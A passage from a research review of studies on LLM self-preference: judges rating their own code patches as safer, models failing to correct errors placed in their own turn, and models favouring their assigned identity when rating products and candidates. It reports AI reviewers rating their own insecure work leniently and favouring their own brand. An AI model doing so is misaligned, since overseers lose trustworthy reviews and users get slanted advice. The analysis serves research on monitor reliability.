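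Starting a new conversation is a more dependable remedy because the baseline format is itself a new conversation. Developers may still choose a follow-up question because it is easy to build and needs less computation, since the model can reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. They may also miss the problem if they test the reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's patches, and then use it to check the model's own patches, on which it performs worst.

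### Essays and the direction of the shift

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate how harmful essays about ethical questions were. They describe these tests as off-policy and report that shifts in the model's own favour were more common than shifts against it, with larger effects in the previous-turn format. But their table of average shifts seems to contradict this:

| Model | Average shift (points) |
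|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.54 |
| GPT-oss-20b | +0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.15 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.79 |
| GPT-5-nano | −1.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −2.42 |

According to the caption, a higher value means more self-attribution bias. On that reading, seven of the ten models gave lower ratings to essays attributed to themselves, and Gemma 3 27B's ratings were lower by almost a quarter of the scale.

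Counting shifts and averaging them can give different answers, because a few large shifts can outweigh many small ones. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), contains the same ten values and also gives the share of ratings that moved in each direction. In the previous-turn format, 57.3% of the essay ratings moved in the model's favour and 14.6% moved against it. In the same-turn format, the shares were 48.4% and 26.6%. The unfavourable shifts could cancel the favourable ones only if they were about four times as large on average in the previous-turn format and nearly twice as large in the same-turn format, which is possible but would be odd in so many models.

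A mistake about the sign is the simpler explanation. Khullar and colleagues subtract the baseline rating from the self-attributed one, so a negative value on a harmfulness scale would mean leniency towards the model's own essay. The ten values average −0.48, which would be a modest bias in the model's favour and match the text's description. The ranking would be reversed, with Gemma 3 27B the most lenient towards itself and Claude 3.5 Haiku the harshest. The 2025 version supports this reading because it describes attribution as lowering the harmfulness scores.

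That version has its own inconsistencies. Its main text puts the share of downward shifts at about a quarter in the same-turn format and a third in the previous-turn format, well below the shares in its table. It also says that the researchers used text generated by the models for every task except computer use, so the essays may not have been off-policy in the same sense as another model's patch. The essay results are therefore weak evidence about the size of the off-policy effect and can't settle its direction by themselves.

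### Weak and systematic effects of explicit labels

Khullar and colleagues tested explicit labels by keeping insecure patches in the baseline format and changing only the statement of authorship. They told the judge that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention authorship. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, an effect the researchers call weak. Chae and colleagues tested only explicit labels and describe the bias they found as systematic.

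The two descriptions are easier to compare when each result is given as a share of its scale's full range, which is 6 points for a scale from 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Share of range |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar, explicit wordings | typically up to 0.5 | up to 5% |
| Chae, story constraints, average | 0.43 | 7.2% |
| Chae, story constraints, Coherence only | 0.29 | 4.8% |
| Chae, research proposals, Overall | 0.196 | 2.2% |
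| Chae, research proposals, Expected Effectiveness | 0.047 | 0.5% |

The shift for research proposals is well within the differences that Khullar and colleagues call weak. The average shift for story constraints is a little too large to count as weak, equivalent to about 0.7 points on their scale. But whether code is insecure is less a matter of taste than whether a set of story ingredients is original, and for Coherence, perhaps the least subjective of the story scales, the label effect is just inside the 5% range.

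"Weak" and "systematic" are also compatible descriptions, because a small effect can appear in nearly every judge. Half a point looks minor to Khullar and colleagues because they compare explicit labels with the much larger shifts they found under implicit attribution. Chae and colleagues test whether the effect differs from zero, and they had enough ratings to detect a small one. Their 95% interval for Originality extends only about 0.07 points on either side of the estimate, roughly 1% of the scale.

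The contrast between explicit and implicit attribution isn't always large. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that, under implicit attribution, models raised the correctness ratings of their own answers to open questions by an average of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is 9.7% of the range, not far above the effect of explicit attribution on story constraints. Implicit attribution may have the larger effect only on some tasks, of which code review is the best documented.

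The studies' numbers are compatible but don't confirm each other, because the effects could run in opposite directions. Khullar and colleagues report in their text how close the ratings were across wordings, but not whether "your action" produced the more lenient ones. A judge that was half a point harsher on patches labelled as its own would fit their description but contradict Chae and colleagues' findings.

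Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it wrote a patch might have little effect because the patch is in the user's turn, so nothing in the transcript supports the claim. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in the model's own turn, which is evidence that the model wrote it. This would explain why position affects ratings more than an explicit label does, but not why a model would be lenient towards its own work at all.

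### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model might rate its patch highly to stay consistent with having written it. This resembles choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to judge an option more favourably after choosing it. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues on the latitudes of cities tests for this more directly than a quality rating does.

They measured the model's confidence before and after a second prompt, using the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictitious second LLM, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. When the advice was blanked out, the second prompt contained no new information about the city.

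When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer. Its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 when the first answer was hidden. The model received no new information about the city between answers, so the extra confidence came from seeing the first one. When advice contradicted the first answer, the model switched in 39.2% of cases with that answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

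Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule out two simple mechanisms:

- The model might copy the visible answer without reading the question again. They gave it an easy task, to say which of two numbers was even, and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its real answer only 8.8% of the time.
- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the model. They invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, so that both the evidence and the answer were there. The model still changed its mind less often when it could see its answer (17.2%, against 33.2%).

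The planted answer resembles an off-policy prefill, and the model mostly rejected it. This fits the finding that position alone has little effect, but the planted answer was also obviously wrong. A fairer comparison would use a planted answer that the model could plausibly have given.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, because it disappeared in the follow-up that credited the visible answer to another LLM. But the original prompt both placed the answer in the model's turn and called it "your original answer", so the experiment can't show whether the bias depends on the position, the words or both.

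The result also suggests that a prompt can strongly affect a model's judgement by denying that the model wrote the draft. Crediting the visible answer to another model removes the judge's reason to stay consistent with it. Saying "you wrote this" about a patch in the user's turn may do much less to create such a reason. If Khullar and colleagues' judges were in fact told that another model had written the off-policy patches, that denial could explain part of the difference between on-policy and off-policy ratings.

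Their multiple-choice tests also point to consistency. Models rated every option, chose one and then rated all the options again. To separate a model's preference for its own choice from a preference for any selected option, the researchers compared its real choice with options they had selected for it. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes one set of 1,000 questions with no valid answer, where the models still became highly confident in their answers after giving them. The title of a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), states a similar conclusion about confidence in general.

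Consistency alone does not easily explain the off-policy result. A model's only record of a conversation is the transcript, so a planted patch should commit it as much as one it wrote. If the previous-turn format raises ratings only for patches the judge wrote, the judge must be recognizing something in those patches as its own.

Another possibility, raised by a reader of the LessWrong summary, is that the model rates the patch more highly because the text appears twice in the conversation, or because the conversation includes the steps that led to it. Repetition is an unlikely cause for code correctness, since the printed previous-turn prompt contains the patch only once. The effect of the steps is harder to rule out, because a good explanation can make a bad patch look better. An experimenter could test this by pasting the whole conversation into a user turn, so that the model reads the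 same steps but the patch is no longer in the model's own earlier turn.

### Errors that the judge cannot detect

A model that misinterprets a problem may write a faulty patch and then miss the fault for the same reason. This can happen even if the model does not favour its own work. It would also miss the fault in a patch by another model that made the same mistake.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* shows that difficulty in assessing quality can inflate measures of self-preference. Among judges that wrote out their reasoning on a set of mathematical problems, the paper's correction for this difficulty reduced measured self-preference in all five models, including from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The remaining preference was statistically significant in three of the five.

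Blind spots can't explain a difference between formats by themselves, because the judge has the same blind spots in all of them. In the baseline format, the judges separated their own passing and failing patches almost perfectly, so they could detect most of the errors. Something in the other two formats kept the ratings from reflecting that ability.

A weaker version of the explanation remains possible. A cue about authorship may more easily sway a judge that is only half sure a patch is wrong. The judge would often be unsure about its own errors, since it probably would not have made an error it was sure of. This would produce a larger effect on incorrect patches and on the judge's own patches, even if it could not tell which patches were its own. One test would be to compare a judge's own patches with other models' patches that it was equally unsure about in the baseline format. The next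 section covers experiments that plant the same error in both turns, which keeps the difficulty of the error constant.

### Recognising the text or its position

Khullar and colleagues believe that the models recognise their own answers "in some way". Panickssery and colleagues define self-recognition as the ability to distinguish one's own outputs from text by others, and point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. Recognition would explain why the effect concentrates on on-policy patches, but not why the same patches get no clear bonus in the baseline format, where their style and content are just as recognisable. The idea that models reward text they find predictable doesn't explain this either, because in a new conversation a patch is still about as predictable to the model that wrote it.

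The assistant's turn must therefore contribute something, and Li, Li and colleagues (October 2026) examined what that might be in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They put the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the internal activity of 25 open-weight models. In the activity of 13 models, the user and system versions resembled each other more than either resembled the assistant version.

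Seven of those 13 models also named themselves as the author when asked who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere. None of the 12 models without the internal difference could do this.

Li and colleagues then edited the internal difference in six of the seven models, one of them in two modes. When they gave an assistant message the internal values of a user message, the models almost stopped claiming to have written it. For most of the models, this edit changed only eight directions in each layer. The reverse edit made the models claim user messages more often, though in some cases only slightly. The edits did not just disrupt the models, because answers to questions about the message's content or simple arithmetic were unaffected, with at least 93% correct under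 every edit.

Li and colleagues did not require the text to come from the model being tested, so by recognition they mean identifying the text's role in the conversation. Panickssery and colleagues mean detecting a model's own writing, which a model may fail to do even if it can identify the role. If Khullar and colleagues' off-policy results are right, identifying the role is not enough to make a judge lenient, because patches planted in the model's earlier turn have the same role as patches it wrote.

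Li and colleagues did not ask for ratings, so their experiment does not show whether this internal difference causes leniency. Two of the models that recognised their assistant messages, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, also served as judges for Khullar and colleagues, so researchers could apply the edits while these models rate their own patches in the previous-turn format. If the extra points disappeared along with the claim of authorship, the bias would depend on the role. If the model denied writing the patch but still overrated it, the cause would more likely be the patch itself or the conversation that led to it.

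## Correcting the same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

A model that overlooks a fault in its own patch may be unable to detect it. Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, designed *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, revised 2026) to rule this out. The benchmark places the same error in either the model's turn or the user's and measures how often the model then reaches the right answer.

### One wrong answer in two places

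One of the simplest items pairs the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In the external condition, the user's message contains both sentences, and the model replies in a new turn. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong answer is prefilled in the assistant's turn, which stays open so that the model can continue. In Tsui's example, the model in the external condition tells the user that 3 is incorrect and that the answer is 2. In the internal condition, it ends its turn without correcting the error.

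The errors are deliberately off-policy. If a model corrects an error in the user's message, lack of knowledge cannot explain its failure to correct the same error in its own turn. Three datasets cover different levels of difficulty. The accuracies are averages over 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Dataset | Items | Type of error | Correct, error in user's turn | Correct, error in model's turn |
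|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into a worked solution | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Genuine mistake in a model's solution to a harder problem | 62.0% | 20.0% |

### The blind-spot formula

Tsui summarises the gap in one number:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}.$$

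Accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the correct final answer. The blind spot is 0 if accuracy is the same whichever turn contains the error, 1 if the model never recovers from errors in its own turn, and negative if it recovers from those more often than from errors in the user's turn. If the model corrects none of the errors in the user's turn, Tsui sets the value to 0.

For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 0.556 on GSM8K-SC with the error in the user's turn and 0.363 with the error in its own. Its blind spot is therefore 1 - 0.363 / 0.556, or 0.347. Before fine-tuning, the accuracies were 0.652 and 0.019, and the blind spot was 0.971.

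The blind spot is a ratio, so it can mislead when the model is weak in both conditions. On PRM800K-SC, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the right answer for 38.2% of errors in the user's turn and 8.0% of errors in its own, a blind spot of 0.789. On GSM8K-SC the figures were 88.4% and 32.8%, which gives a smaller blind spot of 0.629 even though the gap in percentage points is almost twice as wide.

### Differences between models

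The blind spot averaged 64.5% over the 14 open models, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the open models also averaged a blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

Individual models differ widely from these averages. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout answered 97.6% of the trivial questions correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 0.4%. The blind spot also does not grow steadily with difficulty. Sonnet 4's was largest on the trivial questions (57.2%), while Haiku's was smallest on them (15.7%).

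Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B offers the clearest comparison because it can run with or without this reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, its average accuracy was 4.5% without reasoning and 89.4% with it. Both modes use the same weights, so the model did not lack the knowledge to correct the error.

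The newest models in the benchmark date from 2025, and experimenters can't write into the assistant's turn in most commercial models. Readers therefore can't assume the averages hold for current flagship models, especially those that reason before answering.

### Errors that the models made themselves

Planted errors may differ from those a model would make, so Tsui took mistakes that small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected. Each mistake was then put in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

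Selection explains much of the drop, because a model often can't solve a problem it has already got wrong. In one collection, the success rates were 6.1% to 9.9%, and leaving out two sources of very hard problems raised them to 10.5% to 12.5%. The blind-spot formula doesn't help here, because accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by selection and the result would always be 1.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Correcting an error in the user's turn is evidence that a model has that knowledge, but a model that fails to correct it may either lack the knowledge or again fail to use it. The percentages do not isolate the effect of the role, because a model sometimes solves a problem on a second attempt, and the experiment gave it no second attempt with the error still in its own turn.

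Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied errors that models made themselves and left those errors in the model's turn. Four open models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. Their average confidence in the first wrong step was still between 95.3% and 99.9%. Replacing the stated confidence with 10% produced a correction rate 3.7 to 22.5 points higher than replacing it with 95%. The models could therefore repair some of their own errors, but they gave almost no sign of noticing them. Theron didn't test the same errors in the user's turn, so this doesn't show that the models missed them because they were in the model's turn.

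### Training data and fine-tuning

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. These are mostly polished answers that rarely show the writer making a mistake and then fixing it. To check this, Tsui counted "correction markers", words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "No". In ordinary instruction datasets such as OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

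The counts better explain why a model rarely corrects itself than why it matters whose turn the error is in, because the same models do use these words in response to users' errors. On GSM8K-SC, they use them 179.5% more in response to users' errors than to errors in their own turn.

Fine-tuning tests the explanation more directly. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model can't have learned the answers from them. It seems to have learned to revise its own writing in general.

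The blind spot shrank partly because the denominator of its formula, accuracy on the user's errors, also shrank. After fine-tuning, this accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.556 on GSM8K-SC, and it also fell on SCLI5. If it had stayed at 0.652, the blind spot on GSM8K-SC would be 0.443 instead of 0.347. Most of the improvement is real, though, because accuracy on errors in the model's own turn rose from 0.019 to 0.363.

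### Appending "Wait"

Adding the word "Wait" has an even larger effect. When Tsui put it straight after the error in the model's turn, the average blind spot fell by 89.3% without any training. Accuracy rose to 95.7% on SCLI5, 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it wouldn't penalize a model that reversed every answer after "Wait". Such a model would score perfectly on about half of SCLI5, because those questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller. Reversal isn't enough to solve a multi-step problem, so the GSM8K-SC result is better evidence of real correction.

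Prompting a model to doubt itself can also lower its accuracy. When Theron inserted the low confidence score after correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points. Adding "Wait" to every answer might cause a similar loss, although Theron used a confidence score and not that word.

### The conversational-role direction

To find out what differs inside the model, Tsui compared the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in the two conditions. A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, or vector. Let $h_{\text{int}}^{(i)}$ be the vector at the last token of error $i$ when the error is in the model's turn, and $h_{\text{ext}}^{(i)}$ the vector when it is in the user's. The average difference over $N$ errors,

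$$d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_{\text{int}}^{(i)}-h_{\text{ext}}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction.

Tsui then ran the internal condition again and subtracted a multiple of $d$ at that token in layer 13. This should make the model process the error more like one in the user's message. Tsui calculated $d$ on GSM8K-SC alone but applied it to all three datasets. The table gives accuracies for $3d$ and, as a control, for a random vector of the same length.

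| Model and dataset | Error in model's turn | Steered | Random vector | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCLI5 | 0.136 | 0.486 | 0.000 | 0.797 |
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 0.019 | 0.258 | 0.019 | 0.652 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 0.020 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 0.181 |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 0.190 | 0.314 | 0.191 | 0.895 |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 0.141 | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.576 |

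Steering significantly outperformed the random vector in every row except Qwen on SCLI5, where there was little room for improvement. Steering restored only part of the missing accuracy. At five times $d$, Qwen reached 0.608 on GSM8K-SC, but Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 dropped to 0.273. At that strength, Llama also occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as it would when replying to a user.

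The word "Wait" seems to work differently. It raised accuracy sharply but barely moved the internal activity along $d$ (by an average of 0.09 of its length in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen). There are therefore at least two ways to trigger a correction, and only one involves $d$.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a comparable direction, mainly in Qwen 3.5 9B, that makes a model's output more like a user's. This supports the idea that models represent role in a way that can be steered, but the experiment was about simulated users, not error correction.

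### Role, position and authorship

Tsui claims only that conversational role controls correction, and explicitly does not claim that authorship does. Moving the error to another turn changes both the role marker and the error's position relative to the model's reply. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when it is in the assistant's turn, the model has to continue that turn, and the obvious way to continue after a complete answer is to stop. The direction $d$ could represent either difference, or both. The models also didn't write the planted errors, so the main experiment never compares a model's real work with someone else's.

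The open assistant turn may also explain an apparent conflict with the experiment on inflated ratings of earlier turns, where the inflation mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch. In that experiment, the user asked for a rating, which gave the model a reason to look at the patch again. Tsui's models received no such request. If this difference explains the conflict, asking the model to check its answer should shrink the blind spot.

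In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim in a passage of the model's own reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In the other conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, as the output of a tool, or in a "memory" block of the system prompt. They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks per combination.

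In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one added copy significantly increased the share of replies that named the claim and rejected it, and the most effective copy raised that share by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, a copy in a user message raised it from 53.3% to 93.3%. Models that already corrected most errors, including some reasoning models, gained little.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a second copy of the claim helps just because it repeats the claim close to the end of the prompt. Using Qwen2.5-72B, they placed the copy in the same position but inside the model's own reasoning. The correction rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% for the memory block. Position alone therefore can't explain the effect, which addresses part of the problem that Tsui's design leaves open.

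But role is also only part of the explanation. When the researchers replaced the word "memory" with a meaningless tag in the same system role, the rate was only 30.0%. Brackets or other markings that assign no role gave 33.3% to 40.0%, close to the 43.3% for a plain user message. For this model, much of the benefit of a user message may come from setting the claim apart as something the model can refer to, a property Chen and colleagues call "addressability".

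Their measure also differs from Tsui's because it counts only whether a model names the error. The accuracy of the final answers did not change significantly. When the wrong claim appeared only in their own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B still reached the right answer in 76.7% and 70.0% of cases, often by ignoring the claim and working out the answer again. A request to audit may therefore fix many answers even when the model never names the error, although the tasks differ too much from Tsui's for a direct comparison.

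*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a separate session, on the hypothesis that the model will then treat the work as external input. The paper does not measure the blind spot itself.

### A spectral account

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical explanation. They ask whether a small disturbance in the model's internal state fades or grows as the model writes. Let $h_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let the matrix $J_t$ describe how a small change in the previous state alters it. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a disturbance over $T$ steps:

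$$F_T=J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1.$$

The spectral radius $\rho(F_T)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of this matrix. Repeated application of $F_T$ shrinks every disturbance if the spectral radius is below 1 and makes some disturbances grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho(F_T)\ge 1$.

They argue that an error in the model's own output then persists and makes the wrong continuation look at least as likely as the right one. By contrast, a user's error enters as fixed text, which the model can evaluate from a separate starting point. The theorem assumes that each step adds a smooth update to the previous state, that no step amplifies a disturbance beyond a fixed limit, and that one eigenvalue dominates. A fourth assumption, which limits the size of training updates, matters only for a separate result about reinforcement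 learning.

The estimates seem to fit. The radius was 1.31 for Llama-3-8B and 1.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, which had blind spots above 60%, and below 1 for two reasoning models with blind spots under 10%. The argument has serious gaps, however:

- In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text. The theory explains the blind spot by a difference that the experiment does not contain.
- A disturbance that grows might just as well be easier to detect. The proof asserts the opposite without deriving it.
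- According to the theory, a word such as "Wait" works if its relative effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, exceeds $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. The proof actually derives that $\kappa$ must be smaller than this.
- For $\rho\ge1$, where the blind spot is supposed to exist, that threshold is zero or negative, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call it vacuous. They explain the success of "Wait" with $\rho=0.95$, a value at which their theorem predicts no blind spot.

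The reported data also raise doubts. Petrova and Vejsiu give an uncorrected average of 64.5% for four models, but their values for those models (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 35.7%. Tsui found the same 64.5% for 14 largely different models. Unless others reproduce the measurements and repair the proofs, the account is not a reliable explanation of the blind spot.

### The user's errors and flattery

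Models correct an error more readily when it appears in the user's turn than when it appears in their own. A tendency to avoid criticising the user can't explain this blind spot, because it would have the opposite effect.

This does not contradict the evidence for feedback sycophancy. A model could soften its criticism of an essay because the user wrote it and still catch more errors in the user's turn than in its own. The user in Tsui's prompts also shows no attachment to the wrong answer. A message that contains a question and the statement "The answer is 3" reads more like a request to check the answer than a request for praise.

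Instructions can make a model more accepting of outside claims. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from its own reasoning in 83.3% of mathematics tasks, but adopted the same kind of claim from a user, a tool or a memory block in no more than 3.3%. Telling the model to treat the memory block as true and not verify it raised the rate for memory to 70%. A user who insists on an answer might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test that.

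An experimenter could combine the two lines of research by adding "I worked hard on this solution" to the user's message in *Self-Correction Bench*. If the models then corrected fewer of the user's errors, the blind spot would shrink even though they were no better at correcting their own. On GSM8K-SC, for instance, if external accuracy fell from 88.1% to 60%, the blind spot calculated from the average accuracies would drop from 0.79 to 0.70.

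## Assigned identity and real origin

*Self-Correction Bench* inserts errors the model never made into the model's own turn. Telling GPT-4o that it is Gemini can create a similar mismatch in identity. If it then favours "itself", the preference could be for Gemini, the name in the prompt, or for GPT-4o, the model that is answering. The same problem arises when a draft's label names the wrong source.

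### The word-association task

Lehr and colleagues ran 72 experiments on assigned identity, with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-association task like those psychologists use to study people's attitudes. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a shuffled list of eight positive words, such as "love" and "wonderful", and eight negative words, such as "war" and "failure". It has to write one of the names after each word.

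A positive word counts as self-preferential if the model gives it to its own name, and a negative word does if the model gives it to its rival's. The score for an answer is the share of its words that are self-preferential. A score of 1 means the model gave its own name all the positive words and its rival's all the negative ones, 0 means the opposite, and 0.5 means no overall preference.

On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o averaged 0.984 against Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 also strongly favoured their own names. But when Lehr and colleagues repeated the test through OpenAI's API, the interface that other programs use, GPT-4o averaged 0.527, not significantly different from 0.5.

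The difference between the website and the API was traced to the system prompt. The website's prompt begins with a line identifying the model as ChatGPT, but the API supplies no such line. Without it, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered Claude 2.0.

GPT-4o usually gave nearly all the good words to one name. The reported effect size implies that most scores were close to 0 or 1, and they averaged 0.527 because GPT-4o favoured the two names about equally often (GPT in 125 answers and Gemini in 114, with one tie). A weak cue could therefore decide where all 16 words went, which makes the task prone to the same exaggeration as votes for the "best post".

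### Changing the model's name

Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt that identified the model by either its real name or its rival's. In both cases, the scores below measure preference for the model's real name.

| Model and rival | Told its real name | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen | 0.643 | 0.063 |
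| Qwen3 VL 235B, Llama | 0.991 | 0.318 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral | 0.958 | 0.606 |
| Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek | 0.913 | 0.393 |

The false name lowered every score and almost completely reversed GPT-4o's preference. But the assigned identity was not the only influence. DeepSeek still preferred its real name when the prompt identified it as Mistral, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no significant preference either way. These models may have learned favourable associations with their developers' names in training, which a false system prompt would not erase.

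To remove such associations with the rival, Lehr and colleagues invented a model called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that had supposedly trained it. GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Kingo was 0.923 when the prompt told it that it was ChatGPT and 0.001 when the prompt told it that it was Kingo. As Kingo, it also assigned every positive word to Ramp AI and every negative word to OpenAI. The models can't have learned a good reputation for Kingo in training, so reputation does not explain this reversal. It might still explain the votes for blog posts labelled "Claude".

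Reputation can still outweigh assigned identity. Even when GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who scored 0.380. Altman's score fell to 0.090 when the model was told it was Gemini.

These results also affect how to interpret experiments that use model names as labels. "ChatGPT" is a self label only for a judge that identifies itself as ChatGPT. GPT-4o, used through the API without an identity prompt, may treat the label as just another brand name. Newer models are less likely to have this problem. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 always named their own model family correctly, even when the question presupposed a wrong one.

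### Mere mention, role-play and loyalty

A model might favour a name because the system prompt mentions it, even if the prompt doesn't present the name as the model's own. Lehr and colleagues tested this with three wordings of a denial, such as "You are not ChatGPT". If identity matters, a model's preference for its real name should be weaker when the prompt denies that name than when it denies the rival's. The scores again measure preference for the real name.

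| Wording | GPT-4o, "not ChatGPT" | GPT-4o, "not Gemini" | Gemini, "not Gemini" | Gemini, "not ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not X, but a different prominent model | 0.418 | 0.771 | 0.808 | 0.845 |
| Not X or any other model from its company | 0.504 | 0.378 | 0.870 | 0.711 |
| Not X, but a major model from another family | 0.444 | 0.816 | 0.771 | 0.870 |

Four of the six comparisons went in the predicted direction, three of them significantly, and the other two went significantly the other way. Both of those used the second wording, which denied the model's identity without giving it another, so a denial alone did not have the predicted effect. The other two wordings also told the model that it was a different well-known model, which comes close to naming the rival because the task includes only two names.

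Lehr and colleagues overstate their mixed results when they say that these studies "decisively support" their explanation. The studies do make it unlikely that mentioning a name is enough to produce the preference, because GPT-4o's preference for GPT never rose above 0.504 after "You are not ChatGPT", compared with 0.943 after "You are ChatGPT".

Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model told that it is ChatGPT might act like a product that speaks well of itself. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that a model playing a role should change its behaviour if the role included fairness, so they told the models to be "neutral and unbiased". GPT-4o's scores moved only from 0.943 to 0.835 when it was told it was ChatGPT and from 0.002 to 0.009 when told it was Gemini, though it refused to answer 65 of the 480 queries. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores did not change significantly.

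The preference evidently survives an instruction to be fair, but we cannot infer its origin from that. A model playing ChatGPT could still believe that its answers were fair, much as a loyal employee might when comparing the company's product with a competitor's. The prompt also still assigned the model a character, so the model could try to play that character and be fair at the same time.

Another control used no system prompt and replaced the names with pronouns. GPT-4o almost always matched "I", "me" and "myself" with good words and "they", "not me" and "other" with bad ones (0.999). Gemini 2.0 Flash did so less consistently (0.780). Results were similar for words such as "we" and "them", so the negative phrase "not me" was not the only cause of this pattern.

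No prompt had assigned these models a role, which is the best evidence that the preference doesn't depend on having one. But people tend to write favourably about themselves, and a model trained on their writing could learn to associate "me" with "good" without applying either word to itself. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that such associations in the training text may explain the pattern.

The controls also don't rule out that the model is accommodating whoever wrote the system prompt. A line saying Ramp AI trained the model suggests that someone from Ramp AI is running it, and that person would presumably like to hear good things about Kingo. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the user works for Ramp AI, without changing the model's identity.

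### Job candidates and products

To test whether the associations affect practical judgements, Lehr and colleagues wrote three kinds of request for advice. One described a job candidate who praised one language model and dismissed another. The others described security software and a medical chatbot built on a particular model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered four questions about each on seven-point scales, in 11,520 queries.

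The models gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o did so in all 12 of its tests and Gemini in eight of its 12. Gemini showed no significant preference in three tests and favoured the rival's option in one.

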